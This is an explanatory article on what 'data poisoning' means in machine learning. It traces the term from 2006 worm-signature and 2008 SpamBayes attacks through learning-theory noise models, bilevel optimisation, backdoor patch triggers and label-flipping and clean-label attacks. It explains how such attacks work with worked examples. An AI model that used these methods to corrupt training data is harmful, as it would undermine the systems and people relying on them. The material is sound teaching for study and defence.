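# What "data poisoning" means: definitions in supervised and unsupervised learning, and the confusion over the term

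## Training data, attackers and the first uses of the word "poisoning"

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through the data from which it learns. The attacker adds or alters some of the training examples so that the trained model makes errors that suit the attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a short starting definition in its glossary. It describes data poisoning as a poisoning attack in which "an adversary controls part of the training data". A poisoning attack is any hostile interference with a model during its training.

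People use the term "data poisoning" in different ways. Some writers stretch it to cover accidents, or material that a model reads only after its training has ended. Network engineers also use "poisoning" for an unrelated attack on the stored answers that computers use to look up internet addresses.

### Training, deployment and labels

A machine-learning model's behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model until it fits a collection of examples, called the training data. Once deployed, the model makes predictions about new data.

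The makers of a spam filter collect a few thousand emails, and someone gives each one a label, either spam or legitimate mail ("ham"). The algorithm measures properties of each email, called features, such as whether it contains a given word, and learns which features go with which label.

Learning from labelled examples goes by the name of supervised learning. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, give the standard formal picture. The training set consists of pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ stands for the features of one example and yᵢ for its label. The algorithm searches a class F of candidate functions for the one with the smallest total error:

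f* = argmin over f in F of Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The loss ℓ measures how far a prediction is from the label. Every pair in the training set, including any from an attacker, adds a term to the sum. Data poisoning depends on this, because an attacker who supplies a few of the pairs can change which function training selects.

In unsupervised learning there are no labels, and the algorithm minimises some measure computed from the xᵢ alone. Suppose an antivirus company receives far more suspicious programs than its analysts can identify one by one. A clustering algorithm can group the programs by similar features, such as the system functions they call, and an analyst can then treat each group as a family of malware. Researchers have poisoned unsupervised systems too, and Vassilev and colleagues mention attacks on clustering for malware classification and on anomaly detection in network traffic. An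 attacker may be able to tamper with the spam filter's labels as well as its emails, but someone attacking the clustering algorithm has only the programs to work with.

Systems are often trained more than once. The owner of a spam filter may retrain it every week on the mail that has arrived since, so an email that the deployed filter judges on Monday can be training data by Friday. It is therefore better to think of the two stages as two uses of data than as two periods in a system's life. Some systems update continuously. Barreno and colleagues call these online learners and warn that an adversary could gradually shape how they change, in a way that may be hard to detect.

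### What an attacker wants, knows and controls

Security researchers describe an attack with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker is trying to do and by what means. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) divides the threat model into the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability.

Capability means what the attacker can alter. NIST's short definition of data poisoning is based only on capability, namely control of part of the training data, and applies whatever the attacker's purpose or knowledge. Attackers with the most knowledge carry out white-box attacks, in which they know the training data, the model and how it was built. This is seldom realistic, but it lets a defender study the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little. According to Cinà and colleagues, most black-box poisoning attacks use a substitute model. The attacker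 gathers similar data, trains the substitute on it and designs the attack against the substitute, hoping it will also work on the real model.

Attackers' goals are usually classified by the security property they want to violate. As Cinà and colleagues define these, an attack violates integrity if malicious activity escapes detection while the system otherwise works normally. It violates availability if it stops the system from working properly for legitimate users, and privacy if it extracts private information about the system, its users or its data. For example, a spammer attacks a filter's integrity by getting one kind of advertisement past it, and its availability by making it discard so much real mail that the owner switches it off. With the malware clusters, an integrity attack would get a new program grouped into an old and uninteresting family, and an availability attack would blur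 the distinctions between families until the grouping was useless.

An attacker can also reach some of these goals without altering the training data. The spammer may respell the telltale words until a message gets through. This is called evasion, and it changes an input to a trained model but not the model itself. Evasion and poisoning can both put an advertisement in the inbox, but a poisoned filter has changed and will keep making the error, even for messages that nobody disguised.

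### Causative attacks, noise and pollution

Much of the early research came from network security, where a system often has to learn from traffic sent by the attackers it is meant to stop. In March 2006 Barreno and colleagues proposed a way of classifying attacks on such systems. Their example was an intrusion detector (a program that watches a network for break-ins), and they described an adversary who "mis-trains" it. Their main distinction was between causative attacks, which alter the training process through influence over the training data, and exploratory attacks, which leave training alone and work by other means, such as probing the finished system to discover what it lets through. Evasion is a type of exploratory attack.

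They added two further scales. One ran from targeted attacks, aimed at one data point or a small set, to indiscriminate attacks, which seek any error within a broad class. The other separated attacks on integrity from attacks on availability. The scheme had no separate category for privacy, although they noted that an attack might make a learner reveal information about its internal state.

An attack described in some detail followed two months later. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, and a worm signature is a pattern of bytes that a firewall can use to recognise it. Polygraph, a system from 2005, generated such signatures automatically. It collected suspicious traffic in one pool and innocuous traffic in another, and looked for strings that the suspicious items had in common, since a worm can disguise most of its content but usually has to keep the few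 bytes that break into the target. Its designers expected some harmless traffic to land in the suspicious pool by mistake, and reported that the system could cope even if such noise made up 80% of the pool.

*Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) showed that deliberate noise is much more harmful than accidental noise. In the simulations, each copy of the worm travelled with one or two decoys that closely resembled it but lacked the essential bytes. Polygraph grouped similar items before extracting a signature, and it tended to group each copy with its own decoy instead of with the other copies, so the signature captured the wrong strings. The decoys also contained text fragments common in ordinary web requests, which made a second type of signature, based on adding up scores for suspicious strings, unreliable. In one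 test, the highest threshold that still caught the worm also flagged 11.74% of the innocuous traffic.

The study's headline claim is that 50% noise, or one decoy per worm, is enough for the attack to succeed. One decoy per worm defeated the score-based signatures in 100% of runs in one series and 90% in another, but it defeated all three of Polygraph's signature types at once in only 44.4% and 20% of runs. Two decoys per worm raised those rates to 62.2% and 85%. Perdisci and colleagues tested their own reconstruction of Polygraph because the original software was not public.

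This is data poisoning by NIST's definition. Perdisci and colleagues, however, wrote of "noise injection" and of a worm that could "pollute" the pool, and they placed their work within "the larger field of IDS evasion" (IDS stands for intrusion detection system). "Evasion" is now the standard name for the attacks that textbooks contrast with poisoning, but at the time it could mean any trick that got past a detector.

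### The word "poisoning" arrives

Newsome, Karp and Song, who had designed Polygraph, replied in September 2006 with *Paragraph*. It listed things an adversary might be able to do to a learner, including "suspicious pool poisoning" and "innocuous pool poisoning". This is an early use of the word for training data, though perhaps not the earliest, and its meaning was narrower than today's. Poisoning a pool meant getting misleading samples into it, typically by fooling the rough classifier that did the first sorting. A separate heading, "target feature manipulation", covered an adversary who stuffs real worm samples with irrelevant features while their labels remain correct.

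They thought the second adversary was the more serious problem, because a better first classifier would keep the decoys of Perdisci and colleagues out of the worm pool but would not help against samples that belong there. They estimated that a worm Polygraph could otherwise have stopped after it infected 0.5% of vulnerable machines could use such samples to reach 33%. Early users of the term thought the two kinds of attack worth distinguishing, but both fit NIST's definition, since in each the adversary controls part of the training data.

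In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with over 700,000 downloads, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They assumed that the attacker could write the body of an email but not its headers, and that the victim would always train on the attacker's emails correctly labelled as spam. In the simplest version of the attack, each email contained a whole dictionary. After training on these emails, the filter associated ordinary words with spam and scored legitimate mail as more likely to be spam.

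The arithmetic shows why so few emails suffice. SpamBayes gives each word w a raw score

P(w) = N_H·N_S(w) / (N_H·N_S(w) + N_S·N_H(w))

where N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and ham emails in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) the numbers of each that contain the word. Suppose the set holds 5,000 of each, and a certain word occurs in 20 ham emails and in no spam. Its score is 0. Now add 101 attack emails that all contain it. N_S rises to 5,101 and N_S(w) to 101, and the score jumps to about 0.83. The program smooths these scores and combines those of the most telling words into a verdict of ham, unsure or spam.

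In the experiments, attack emails containing words from internet newsgroups made up 1% of the training messages and caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. A second attack targeted a single expected email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. An attacker who guessed only 30% of the email's words could change how the filter classified it in 60% of cases, but this took 300 attack emails against an inbox of 5,000.

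Nelson and colleagues qualify the 1% figure themselves, noting that attack emails containing a dictionary are very long. In the newsgroup version of the attack, emails making up 2% of the messages contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, or about 86% of the words in the enlarged set. The size of the "part of the training data" an adversary controls therefore depends on whether one counts messages or words.

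Nelson and colleagues assumed that "the adversary can control some of the user's training data", and called this the "contamination assumption". Seventeen years later, NIST's 2025 glossary defined data poisoning in almost the same words. Nelson and colleagues called the attacks "Causative Availability attacks", a term from the vocabulary of 2006, and used the phrase "poisoned inbox" only in passing.

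Their use of "availability" also differs from NIST's. They applied the word whenever legitimate mail ended up in the spam folder, so hiding even one bid counted as an attack on availability. Vassilev and colleagues put targeted poisoning, which changes the outcome for a few chosen inputs, under integrity. The same attack can therefore be called either, and readers comparing papers from different years have to check which convention applies.

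### Who came first

Published accounts disagree about the origin of poisoning attacks. Vassilev and colleagues trace the first ones to worm signature generation in 2006 and spam classification in 2008, while Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, credit Barreno and colleagues with introducing them. Both claims are defensible because they concern different achievements. Barreno and colleagues named a category of attack and mathematically analysed an attack on a simple learner, but their stated contributions do not include an attack on a working system. Perdisci and colleagues demonstrated one experimentally two months later, in their work on worm signature generation. The idea itself dates back at least to 1993, when, as Nelson and colleagues point out, Michael Kearns and Ming Li published a theoretical limit on the error that an adversary can cause by controlling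 a given fraction of the training set.

A handful of papers suggest that "poisoning" became the usual term between 2008 and 2012, though they are too few to fix a date. "Causative" was still the working term in 2008, and *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) became a later reference for it. By 2012, "poisoning" had appeared in the title of *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a study of a common type of classifier. Its introduction cites the 2010 article for the distinction between causative and exploratory attacks, then immediately explains what "poisoning" refers to. Surveys from the 2020s use the word routinely.

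NIST's term "poisoning attack" is broader than "causative attack", which Barreno and colleagues defined in 2006 as an attack that works through the training data. NIST's term also covers an adversary who tampers with the training code or the model's parameters without touching the data. The closest modern equivalent of "causative attack" is therefore the narrower term "data poisoning".

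## The core definition: an adversary who controls part of the training data

NIST's definition sets four conditions: there is an adversary, the adversary controls data, that control covers only part of the data, and a model trains on that data. Many descriptions add a fifth, that the adversary's data affects the finished model.

A restaurant has 100 reported delivery times, all between 5 and 15 minutes and averaging 10, and wants a single number c to predict the next one. If training minimises the total squared error, Σ(xᵢ − c)², then c is the mean, 10. An attacker then replaces two reports of 10 minutes with reports of 110. The times now add up to 1,200 minutes instead of 1,000, so the prediction rises from 10 to 12. If training instead minimises the total absolute error, Σ|xᵢ − c|, then c is the median, the middle of the sorted list. The attack moves two values from the middle of the list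 to the top, so the median shifts by at most two places in the order. Because the original 100 values are packed between 5 and 15, this shift usually barely changes the prediction.

The reports have no labels, only the values xᵢ, and the attacker did not need any. Nothing in the core definition depends on labels.

### Adversaries and noise

The adversary matters to the definition, even though training data also contain mistakes when nobody attacks. Learning theory makes this clear. Its standard framework, PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, is about how accurately an algorithm can learn a rule from a random sample, and researchers have added several kinds of error to it.

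The mildest is random classification noise, in which each label flips independently with the same probability η. A classifier that is wrong on a fraction e of clean examples will disagree with the labels in the noisy data at a rate of η + (1 − 2η)e. As long as η is below one half, this rate rises with e, so the classifier with the fewest real errors also has the fewest apparent ones. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains that learning tolerates random noise because this ordering is preserved. With 40% of labels flipped, classifiers with true error rates of 5% and 10% would have apparent error rates of 41% and 42%. The gap shrinks from five percentage points to one, so training needs more data to detect it.

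In 1985 Leslie Valiant, who had introduced the PAC framework a year earlier, proposed a much harsher model called malicious noise. Each example has an independent probability η of being controlled by an adversary, who can replace both its features and its label with anything. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, quotes Valiant's suspicion that learning might then be "only feasible with very low error rates". Kearns and Li published a limit in 1993 that confirmed his suspicion. To learn a rule with error ε, the rate of malicious noise has to stay below ε/(1 + ε). Equivalently, at noise rate η no fixed decision rule can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η).

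To see why the limit holds, suppose a certain kind of email makes up a fraction ε of all mail, and the learner must decide only whether it is spam or ham. Whenever the adversary gets to choose a training example, it submits that email with the wrong label. The training set then contains the email correctly labelled at a rate of (1 − η)ε and wrongly labelled at a rate of η. These rates are equal when η = ε/(1 + ε). At that rate or above, the adversary can make the data look the same whichever label is correct, so more data will not help. Diochnos calls this type of argument the "method of induced distributions".

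At a noise rate of 10% the limit on the error is about 11.1%, and at one third it is 50%, which is no better than guessing. Random label noise at the same rates would only slow learning down. The definition therefore has to include an adversary, because the same number of errors does far more harm when someone chooses where to put them. The worm decoys of 2006 are a practical example. The theory assumes only that the errors may be the worst possible, whatever the adversary's motives.

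### Adding, replacing and deleting

An adversary could "control" data by adding examples, replacing them, or taking them away. Statisticians have studied the first of these since the 1960s under the name of Huber contamination. Instead of the true distribution D, the data come from a mixture

D′ = (1 − η)D + ηE

where the adversary chooses E. Every clean example stays as it was, and the adversary's examples arrive alongside. With η at 2% and an E that always produces 110, the average of the mixture in the restaurant example is 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 110 = 12.

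Malicious noise is similar, since chance decides which examples the adversary gets to replace. *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise* (2017) describes this adversary as able to add corrupted examples but not remove good ones. Nasty noise lifts that restriction by letting the adversary see the whole clean dataset before picking which examples to corrupt, up to a number that averages η times the size of the dataset.

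This choice nearly doubles the damage at low noise rates. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the best error that a fixed decision rule can guarantee as η/(1 − η) under malicious noise and 2η under nasty noise, or 11.1% and 20% when η is 10%. The nasty adversary does more damage because each corruption removes a correct example as well as adding a wrong one. If the disputed email makes up 20% of the mail, a nasty adversary can relabel half of the copies, corrupting 10% of the dataset and leaving the labels evenly split. A malicious adversary cannot target the correct copies, so it has to match them with an equal number of wrong ones.

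Blanc and colleagues also compared malicious and nasty noise for efficient algorithms, meaning those that finish in a reasonable time. If an algorithm has to work for every possible distribution of data, the difference matters little, because a method that copes with malicious noise can be converted into one that copes with nasty noise at the same rate, with some loss of accuracy. For a single known distribution, the difference can be arbitrarily large, given a standard assumption from cryptography. They construct learning problems that an efficient algorithm can solve at a malicious noise rate η, while no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy when the nasty noise rate is a small fraction of η. Their algorithm for malicious noise looks for identical inputs with opposite labels, since the adversary must be responsible for at least one of each pair. This doesn't work against nasty noise,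 because the adversary can delete the honest copy.

In another model, subtractive contamination, the adversary removes a fraction η of the examples and adds nothing. To compare these powers in the restaurant example, suppose that two of the 100 reports are of 5 minutes, that the attacker wants the mean as high as possible, and that no report may exceed 110 minutes.

| Model | What the attacker does with two changes | Resulting mean |
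|---|---|---|
| Addition (as in Huber contamination) | Adds two reports of 110 | 11.96 |
| Malicious noise | Puts 110 in place of two reports that chance selects | 12 on average |
| Nasty noise | Puts 110 in place of the two shortest reports | 12.1 |
| Subtractive contamination | Deletes the two shortest reports | 10.1 |

Deletion is the weakest of the four here, because it can never push the mean beyond the values that remain. In other tasks it is much stronger. In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, Guy Blanc and Gregory Valiant (2024) consider estimating how many different values a population contains when all of them are equally common. If there may be up to m values, roughly √m examples are enough for a good estimate, even when an adversary who has not seen the sample removes part of the population. Against an adversary who sees the sample before deleting,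 the task takes roughly m examples. With a small sample, the estimate depends mainly on repeated values, and this adversary can delete the repeats.

It makes more sense to count deletion as data poisoning. Replacing an example means deleting it and inserting another, so a definition that covers replacement already includes deletion as one step. Read literally, NIST's wording leaves this in doubt, since someone who only removes examples controls none of those that remain.

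Blanc and Valiant describe all these adversaries with a cost function ρ(x, y), which gives the cost of changing example x into y. The attacker may make any set of changes whose average cost over the dataset is at most 1. Threat models that differ in the attacker's capability differ only in ρ. For nasty noise, every change costs 1/η. At η = 2% that is 50 per change, so the attacker can change two examples in a dataset of 100. For subtractive contamination, a deletion costs 1/η and any other change has infinite cost. For an attacker who can alter only labels, changing a label costs 1/η and changing a feature has infinite cost.

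### How much is "part"?

Poisoning can also be defined without describing how the attacker works. Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020), in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, describe a poisoning attack as changing a training set S into a "close" training set S′. This definition suits anyone who wants to prove that a system is safe, because they only have to show that every training set within a certain distance of the clean one leads to an acceptable model. They don't have to foresee particular attacks. But the distance doesn't show who made the changes. A clerk who mistyped two delivery times could have produced the same S′, so the requirement that there be an adversary has to be stated separately.

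The definition also depends on how one measures distance. Deng and colleagues write that researchers usually use Hamming distance, which they describe as the number of examples "injected and/or removed". Strictly, Hamming distance is the number of places at which two lists of equal length differ. The attack on the restaurant makes two changes by the strict definition, but four by Deng and colleagues' description, because it removes two reports of 10 and adds two of 110. A guarantee that holds for "up to three changes" would therefore cover the attack under the strict definition but not under theirs.

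Neither count measures how far each value moves. Suppose the attacker instead adds 2 minutes to every report. This again adds 200 minutes overall, bringing the total to 1,200 and the mean to 12, but now the median rises by 2 as well. If distance means the number of altered examples, the new attack is as far from the clean data as an attack by replacement can be. But if no value may move by more than 3 minutes, the new attack is allowed and the original one is not.

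Cinà and colleagues describe attacks of this second kind on image classifiers, in which the attacker slightly alters almost every training image. They consider this much control unrealistic, because training data usually comes from many sources and an attacker would rarely control most of them. They find it "not quite surprising" that an attack with so much control succeeds, but they still include these attacks in their survey of data poisoning.

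"Part of the training data" is therefore too strict if it means a minority of the examples. The definition still needs some limit on the attacker, because someone who can rewrite the whole dataset without restriction can choose the resulting model. Limiting the number of examples may not be enough. An attacker who can enter any value in two reports can give the restaurant any mean, and entering 49,510 minutes in each would bring it to 1,000.

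### Attackers who see the clean data and attackers who do not

An attacker with the same control over the data can achieve more or less depending on what they know. Deng and colleagues compare two attackers using a game, a common method in cryptography. Both attackers know the learning algorithm and the distribution from which the clean data will be drawn. The only difference is that the data-aware attacker sees the clean dataset before writing k poisoned examples, while the data-oblivious attacker has to write them before the clean dataset is drawn.

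The learning task is to find which features matter, for example which of a patient's characteristics affect the severity of a disease. The algorithm is LASSO, a form of regression that gives many features a weight of exactly zero. The attacker wins if the poisoned data lead LASSO to select a different set of features. Deng and colleagues imagine a drug company that wants an irrelevant characteristic to seem important so that it can advertise a medicine. They prove that, for certain normally distributed data, the data-aware attacker is strictly stronger. In their experiments, the attacks improved gradually as the attacker saw more of the data, although in some cases seeing 20% of it helped little.

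Blanc and Valiant prove that adversaries who see the sample (adaptive) and adversaries who do not (oblivious) are equivalent. This is compatible with Deng and colleagues' finding that the attacker's knowledge helps, because Deng and colleagues keep the algorithm and the amount of data fixed, while Blanc and Valiant let the defender change the procedure. Their defender collects a much larger dataset and trains on a random part of it, so an attacker who has fitted the poison to the whole dataset does not know which examples the poison will end up next to.

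The equivalence can require a much larger dataset. In Blanc and Valiant's proof, the dataset grows with the fourth power of its original size, so 100 examples would become about 100 million, before other factors. This is an upper bound, so a smaller dataset may be enough, but they also show that some tasks require a substantial increase. They report a later counterexample in which the data can take infinitely many values. There, a finite sample is enough against an oblivious adversary who adds examples, but no finite sample is enough against an adaptive one.

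An attacker who hasn't seen the other reports can shift the restaurant's mean almost as well as one who has, since adding two reports of 110 still brings it to 11.96. A claim that an attack needs only 2% of the data is incomplete without a description of what else the attacker could see.

### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

So far the attacker has had powers and knowledge but no stated aim. A common way to add one is to write poisoning as two nested optimisation problems. In a slightly simplified form of the notation that Cinà and colleagues use:

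maximise over δ in Δ: L(V, θ\*)

subject to: θ\* ∈ argmin over θ of 𝓛(D ∪ D_p^δ, θ)

The second line describes ordinary training. D is the clean data, D_p^δ is the attacker's part of the data after the alterations δ, and θ\* is the set of parameters that gives the lowest training loss 𝓛 on both together. In the first line, the attacker chooses δ from a set Δ of permitted alterations to maximize the error L on some clean examples V. Each line depends on the other, because the attacker has to anticipate how the poison will affect training. This is called a bilevel problem, and the 2012 study of support vector machines already attacked a classifier this way.

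The restaurant example can be solved by hand. Suppose the attacker controls two reports, a and b, each between 0 and 110 minutes, and the other 98 add up to 980. Training gives θ\* = (980 + a + b)/100, which the attacker wants as far as possible from 10. Setting both reports to 0 gives 9.8 and setting both to 110 gives 12, so the solution is 110 for each. Other aims change only the first line. For example, an attacker who wants one particular input misclassified can add a term for that input while keeping the error on everything else low.

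*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) argues against defining data poisoning as an optimisation problem, because that definition leaves out attacks that optimise nothing. For example, an attacker might paste a small magenta square into some of the pictures in a training set and label each of them "airliner". A model trained on the pictures may learn to connect the square with the label, and will then mistake a military jet for an airliner if the square appears in the picture. The attacker has picked a square and a label without solving an optimisation problem. The paper also argues that a defender who accepts the definition has to search for the optimal poison, which is usually computationally intractable.

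In their survey, Cinà and colleagues also note that attacks with a preset pattern require no optimisation. They explain that the standard gradient method for the bilevel problem involves inverting a matrix, which takes time that grows with the cube of the number of parameters and is far too slow for models with millions of them. If only an exact solution counted as poisoning, hardly any attack on a large neural network would qualify.

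The objection does not apply to a weaker reading of the formula, in which every choice of δ in Δ is an attack and the optimisation only ranks them. For example, an attacker who enters two reports of 60 minutes instead of 110 moves the mean to 11. This is not the best attack available, but it is permitted, and the first line of the formula gives it a score. The magenta square is also a permitted choice, and Cinà and colleagues do place preset patterns within a general version of the formula. So Esfandiari and colleagues are right that poisoning should not mean "whatever solves this problem", but the problem is still useful for comparing attacks and finding the worst case.

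Even on the weaker reading, the formula does not cover an attacker who deletes some of the clean data D, because it includes all of D. It also assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss, which training a large network does not guarantee.

The definition that Esfandiari and colleagues offer instead is precise, but it covers only one family of poisoning attacks. An attack, for them, takes a dataset of n labelled examples, applies a possibly random transformation to each of k examples, and leaves the other n − k clean. This describes the magenta square exactly, without any optimisation. But the dataset stays the same size, so the definition excludes an attacker who only adds examples, as they acknowledge. They defend this partly by arguing that a dataset that suddenly grew would raise suspicion. The fixed size also excludes pure deletion, and because k must be smaller than n, so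 are attacks that alter every example. The spam emails of 2008 and the worm decoys of 2006 were both additions, so neither counts as an attack under this definition, although NIST's account of the subject begins with them. The restaurant is excluded too, because its reports have no labels.

### Attempts that fail

Their paper is more helpful on the fifth condition, an effect on the model. It defines an attack, then defines an effective attack by adding a requirement about how the poisoned data change the model's confidence in the attacker's label. Deng and colleagues also distinguish attacks from effective attacks. They measure an attacker by the probability of winning the game, which only makes sense if a losing attempt still counts as an attack.

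An experiment by Esfandiari and colleagues shows why the separation is useful. They pasted a patch into a small share of the images in a traffic-sign dataset, then measured how often the trained model gave patched test images the attacker's label. It did so 1.02% of the time with no poison, 1.54% at a poisoning rate of 0.002%, and 87.77% at a rate of 0.01%. They picked new images to poison in every pass through the data, so these rates are not shares of one fixed file. If poisoning required an effect, the 0.01% case would count and the 0.002% case arguably would not, even though the attacker did the same thing with the same patch in both.

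The restaurant example gives a stronger reason to leave the effect out of the definition. The two false reports move the mean by 2 minutes and barely change the median. If poisoning required an effect, the same file would be poisoned for a restaurant that uses the mean and clean for one that uses the median, and nobody could classify a dataset before knowing who would train on it and how. Without the requirement, a hostile but harmless edit also counts as poisoning, which seems acceptable as long as one reports separately whether the attack succeeded. Whether it succeeded matters to defenders because the detection guarantee that Esfandiari and colleagues prove applies only to effective attacks. A failed attack may go unnoticed and remain in the file for the next model.

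An attack can also fail because the attacker's material never reaches training. Wikipedia publishes periodic copies of its contents, and developers train models on them. Esfandiari and colleagues cite research on an attacker who times a false edit to land just before the copy is made. If a volunteer reverts the edit in time, the attacker has controlled none of the training data and, by NIST's definition, has only attempted data poisoning. If the edit gets into the copy and a model trains on it, the attacker has poisoned the data, even if the model's behaviour doesn't visibly change.

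## Supervised learning: control over examples and labels

In supervised learning, an attacker may control the features of a training example but not its label, or the label but not the features. For example, a spammer writes the emails, but the people who receive them decide which ones to report as spam. Researchers therefore sort attacks by what the attacker can do to the labels. They also sort them by which inputs the trained model gets wrong.

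### A classifier with four examples

Consider a classifier that sorts numbers into two classes, A and B. Its training set has four examples: 0 and 2, labelled A, and 8 and 10, labelled B. Training takes the mean of each class (1 and 9) and puts a threshold midway between them, at 5. The classifier assigns numbers below 5 to A and numbers above 5 to B. Suppose this rule is also correct, so that every number above 5 does belong to B.

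In label flipping, the attacker changes the labels but not the features. If the attacker relabels the 8 as A, class A contains 0, 2 and 8, with a mean of 3.33, and class B contains only the 10. The threshold moves to 6.67. An input at 6, which the clean classifier correctly assigned to B, is now assigned to A.

Which label the attacker flips matters, since relabelling the 10 instead would move the threshold only to 6. The attacker can try every option with four examples, but ten flips among 100 examples allow about 17 trillion combinations. Cinà and colleagues report that finding the best combination is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is always fast. Attackers use approximations, which can do much more damage than flipping labels at random.

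An attacker who can't edit the existing data may still be able to insert mislabelled examples. Adding an 8 labelled A moves the threshold to 6.17. This is a smaller shift than the flip caused, because the genuine 8 still counts towards class B. But an attacker who inserts an example can also choose its features. Adding a 20 labelled A moves the threshold to 8.17, further than any single flip could.

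In clean-label poisoning, the attacker does not control the labels. Suppose the attacker adds a 4, and an honest annotator labels it A. The mean of class A rises to 2 and the threshold to 5.5, so the classifier now assigns an input of 5.2 to A instead of B. Every label in the training set is correct, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack. Correctly labeled examples can also cause large shifts. If the attacker instead adds a 30, which belongs to B, the threshold moves to 8.5 and the classifier misclassifies the genuine 8 as A.

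In a notation close to that of Cinà and colleagues, the attacker turns an example (x, y) into (x + δ, y′). In label flipping, δ = 0 and y′ ≠ y. In a clean-label attack, y′ = y and the attacker changes only the features, by adding δ. Cinà and colleagues call any attack with y′ ≠ y "dirty-label", whether or not it also changes the features. The notation treats every poisoned example as an altered genuine one. If the attacker makes up an example, there is no original y to compare with, so the "correct" label has to mean the one an honest annotator would give it.

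### Who assigns the labels

Some systems learn from their users' feedback. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) points out that a malicious user could gradually poison such a system by giving wrong feedback. Label flipping is a plausible attack here because the user judges examples that come from somewhere else. A dishonest worker paid to label pictures online is in the same position.

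An attacker can insert mislabelled examples more easily where the same person supplies both an item and its description. Cinà and colleagues mention a group of extremists who submitted pictures of portable ovens tagged as "Jewish baby strollers" to poison Google's image search. An attacker can also submit programs to malware collections, but has to rely on someone else's mistake for the wrong label. Researchers gather malware samples from honeypots, which are machines left vulnerable on purpose, and from online services such as VirusTotal, where labelling errors are common.

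Clean-label poisoning suits cases where a competent third party labels the data. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, give the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails. The retailer can get material into the filter's training data by emailing people inside the organisation that uses the filter. An attacker could also leave altered pictures on the web and wait for a program to collect them as training data.

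"Poison Frogs!" (2018) introduced "clean-label" as the name of a new type of attack, in which the attacker does not control the labels. The dictionary emails sent to SpamBayes in 2008 already met that condition, since the victim correctly labelled them as spam.

### Which inputs go wrong

Availability poisoning, also called indiscriminate poisoning, raises the error rate on inputs in general. Targeted poisoning changes the result for a few inputs that the attacker has picked in advance. Subpopulation poisoning falls between the two and affects a group of inputs, such as all the mail from people in one profession. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as a new kind of attack.

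*Fragile Giants* (2024) distinguishes a targeted attacker, who aims at a fixed set of points, from a subpopulation attacker, who aims at a distribution and so wants errors on members of the group that nobody has seen yet. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes availability and targeted attacks as two extremes and subpopulation attacks as more realistic. Some groups are much easier to attack than others, and the same study found wide variation in susceptibility on Adult, a standard dataset of census records.

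With the four-example classifier, the category of attack depends on the future inputs as well as on the poison. Relabelling the 8 causes errors between 5 and 6.67. If future inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the classifier gets about one in six wrong, and the attack looks like availability poisoning. If only one clinic's patients have readings between 5 and 6.67, the same change harms a subpopulation, and if a single known input falls there, it harms just that target. An attack's effect can therefore differ from the attacker's aim, so it helps to state both.

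Poisoning can also reduce availability without causing errors. Cinà and colleagues describe "sponge" poisoning, which makes a model take longer to produce predictions.

The word "targeted" also has a second meaning, which causes confusion. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (Qiu, 2022) defines a targeted attack as one that pushes inputs into a particular wrong class. Cinà and colleagues treat this as a separate property, which they call error specificity. An attack that makes a model classify every stop sign as a speed-limit sign is error-specific but need not be aimed at any particular image. With only two classes, each input has only one possible wrong class, so error specificity no longer distinguishes between attacks.

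Control over labels does not determine which inputs go wrong, and every combination is possible:

| Inputs affected | Attacker controls the labels | Someone else labels correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs in general | Flip labels throughout the training set | Send spam that contains a whole dictionary |
| A subpopulation | Flip labels on examples from one group | Add a 4 to class A, when one group's inputs lie between 5 and 5.5 |
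| A chosen input | Add a copy of that input with a false label | Add a picture that the model will confuse with that input |

### Two early experiments

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov attacked a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. The attacker copies a genuine example and gives the copy the other class's label. The attacker then keeps that label fixed and changes the copy's features in small steps, recalculating the classifier each time and moving in the direction that most increases its error on a separate set of examples. This approximately solves the bilevel problem described earlier.

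They tested the attack on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using pairs such as 7 and 1 and only 100 training images at a time. In the runs they show, adding a single image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run began with a random label flip, and the finished attack did considerably more harm than that flip alone. The results varied a good deal from run to run, which they attribute partly to the small datasets. This was a white-box attack, in which the attacker knew all the training data.

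The altered digits came to look more like their false labels. The lower part of a 7 labelled as a 1, for example, straightened until it resembled a 1. This was still a dirty-label attack, and Biggio and colleagues describe the attacker's control of the labels as an important practical limitation. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) later described the goal as making the classifier misclassify as many samples as possible, so the attack counts as availability poisoning.

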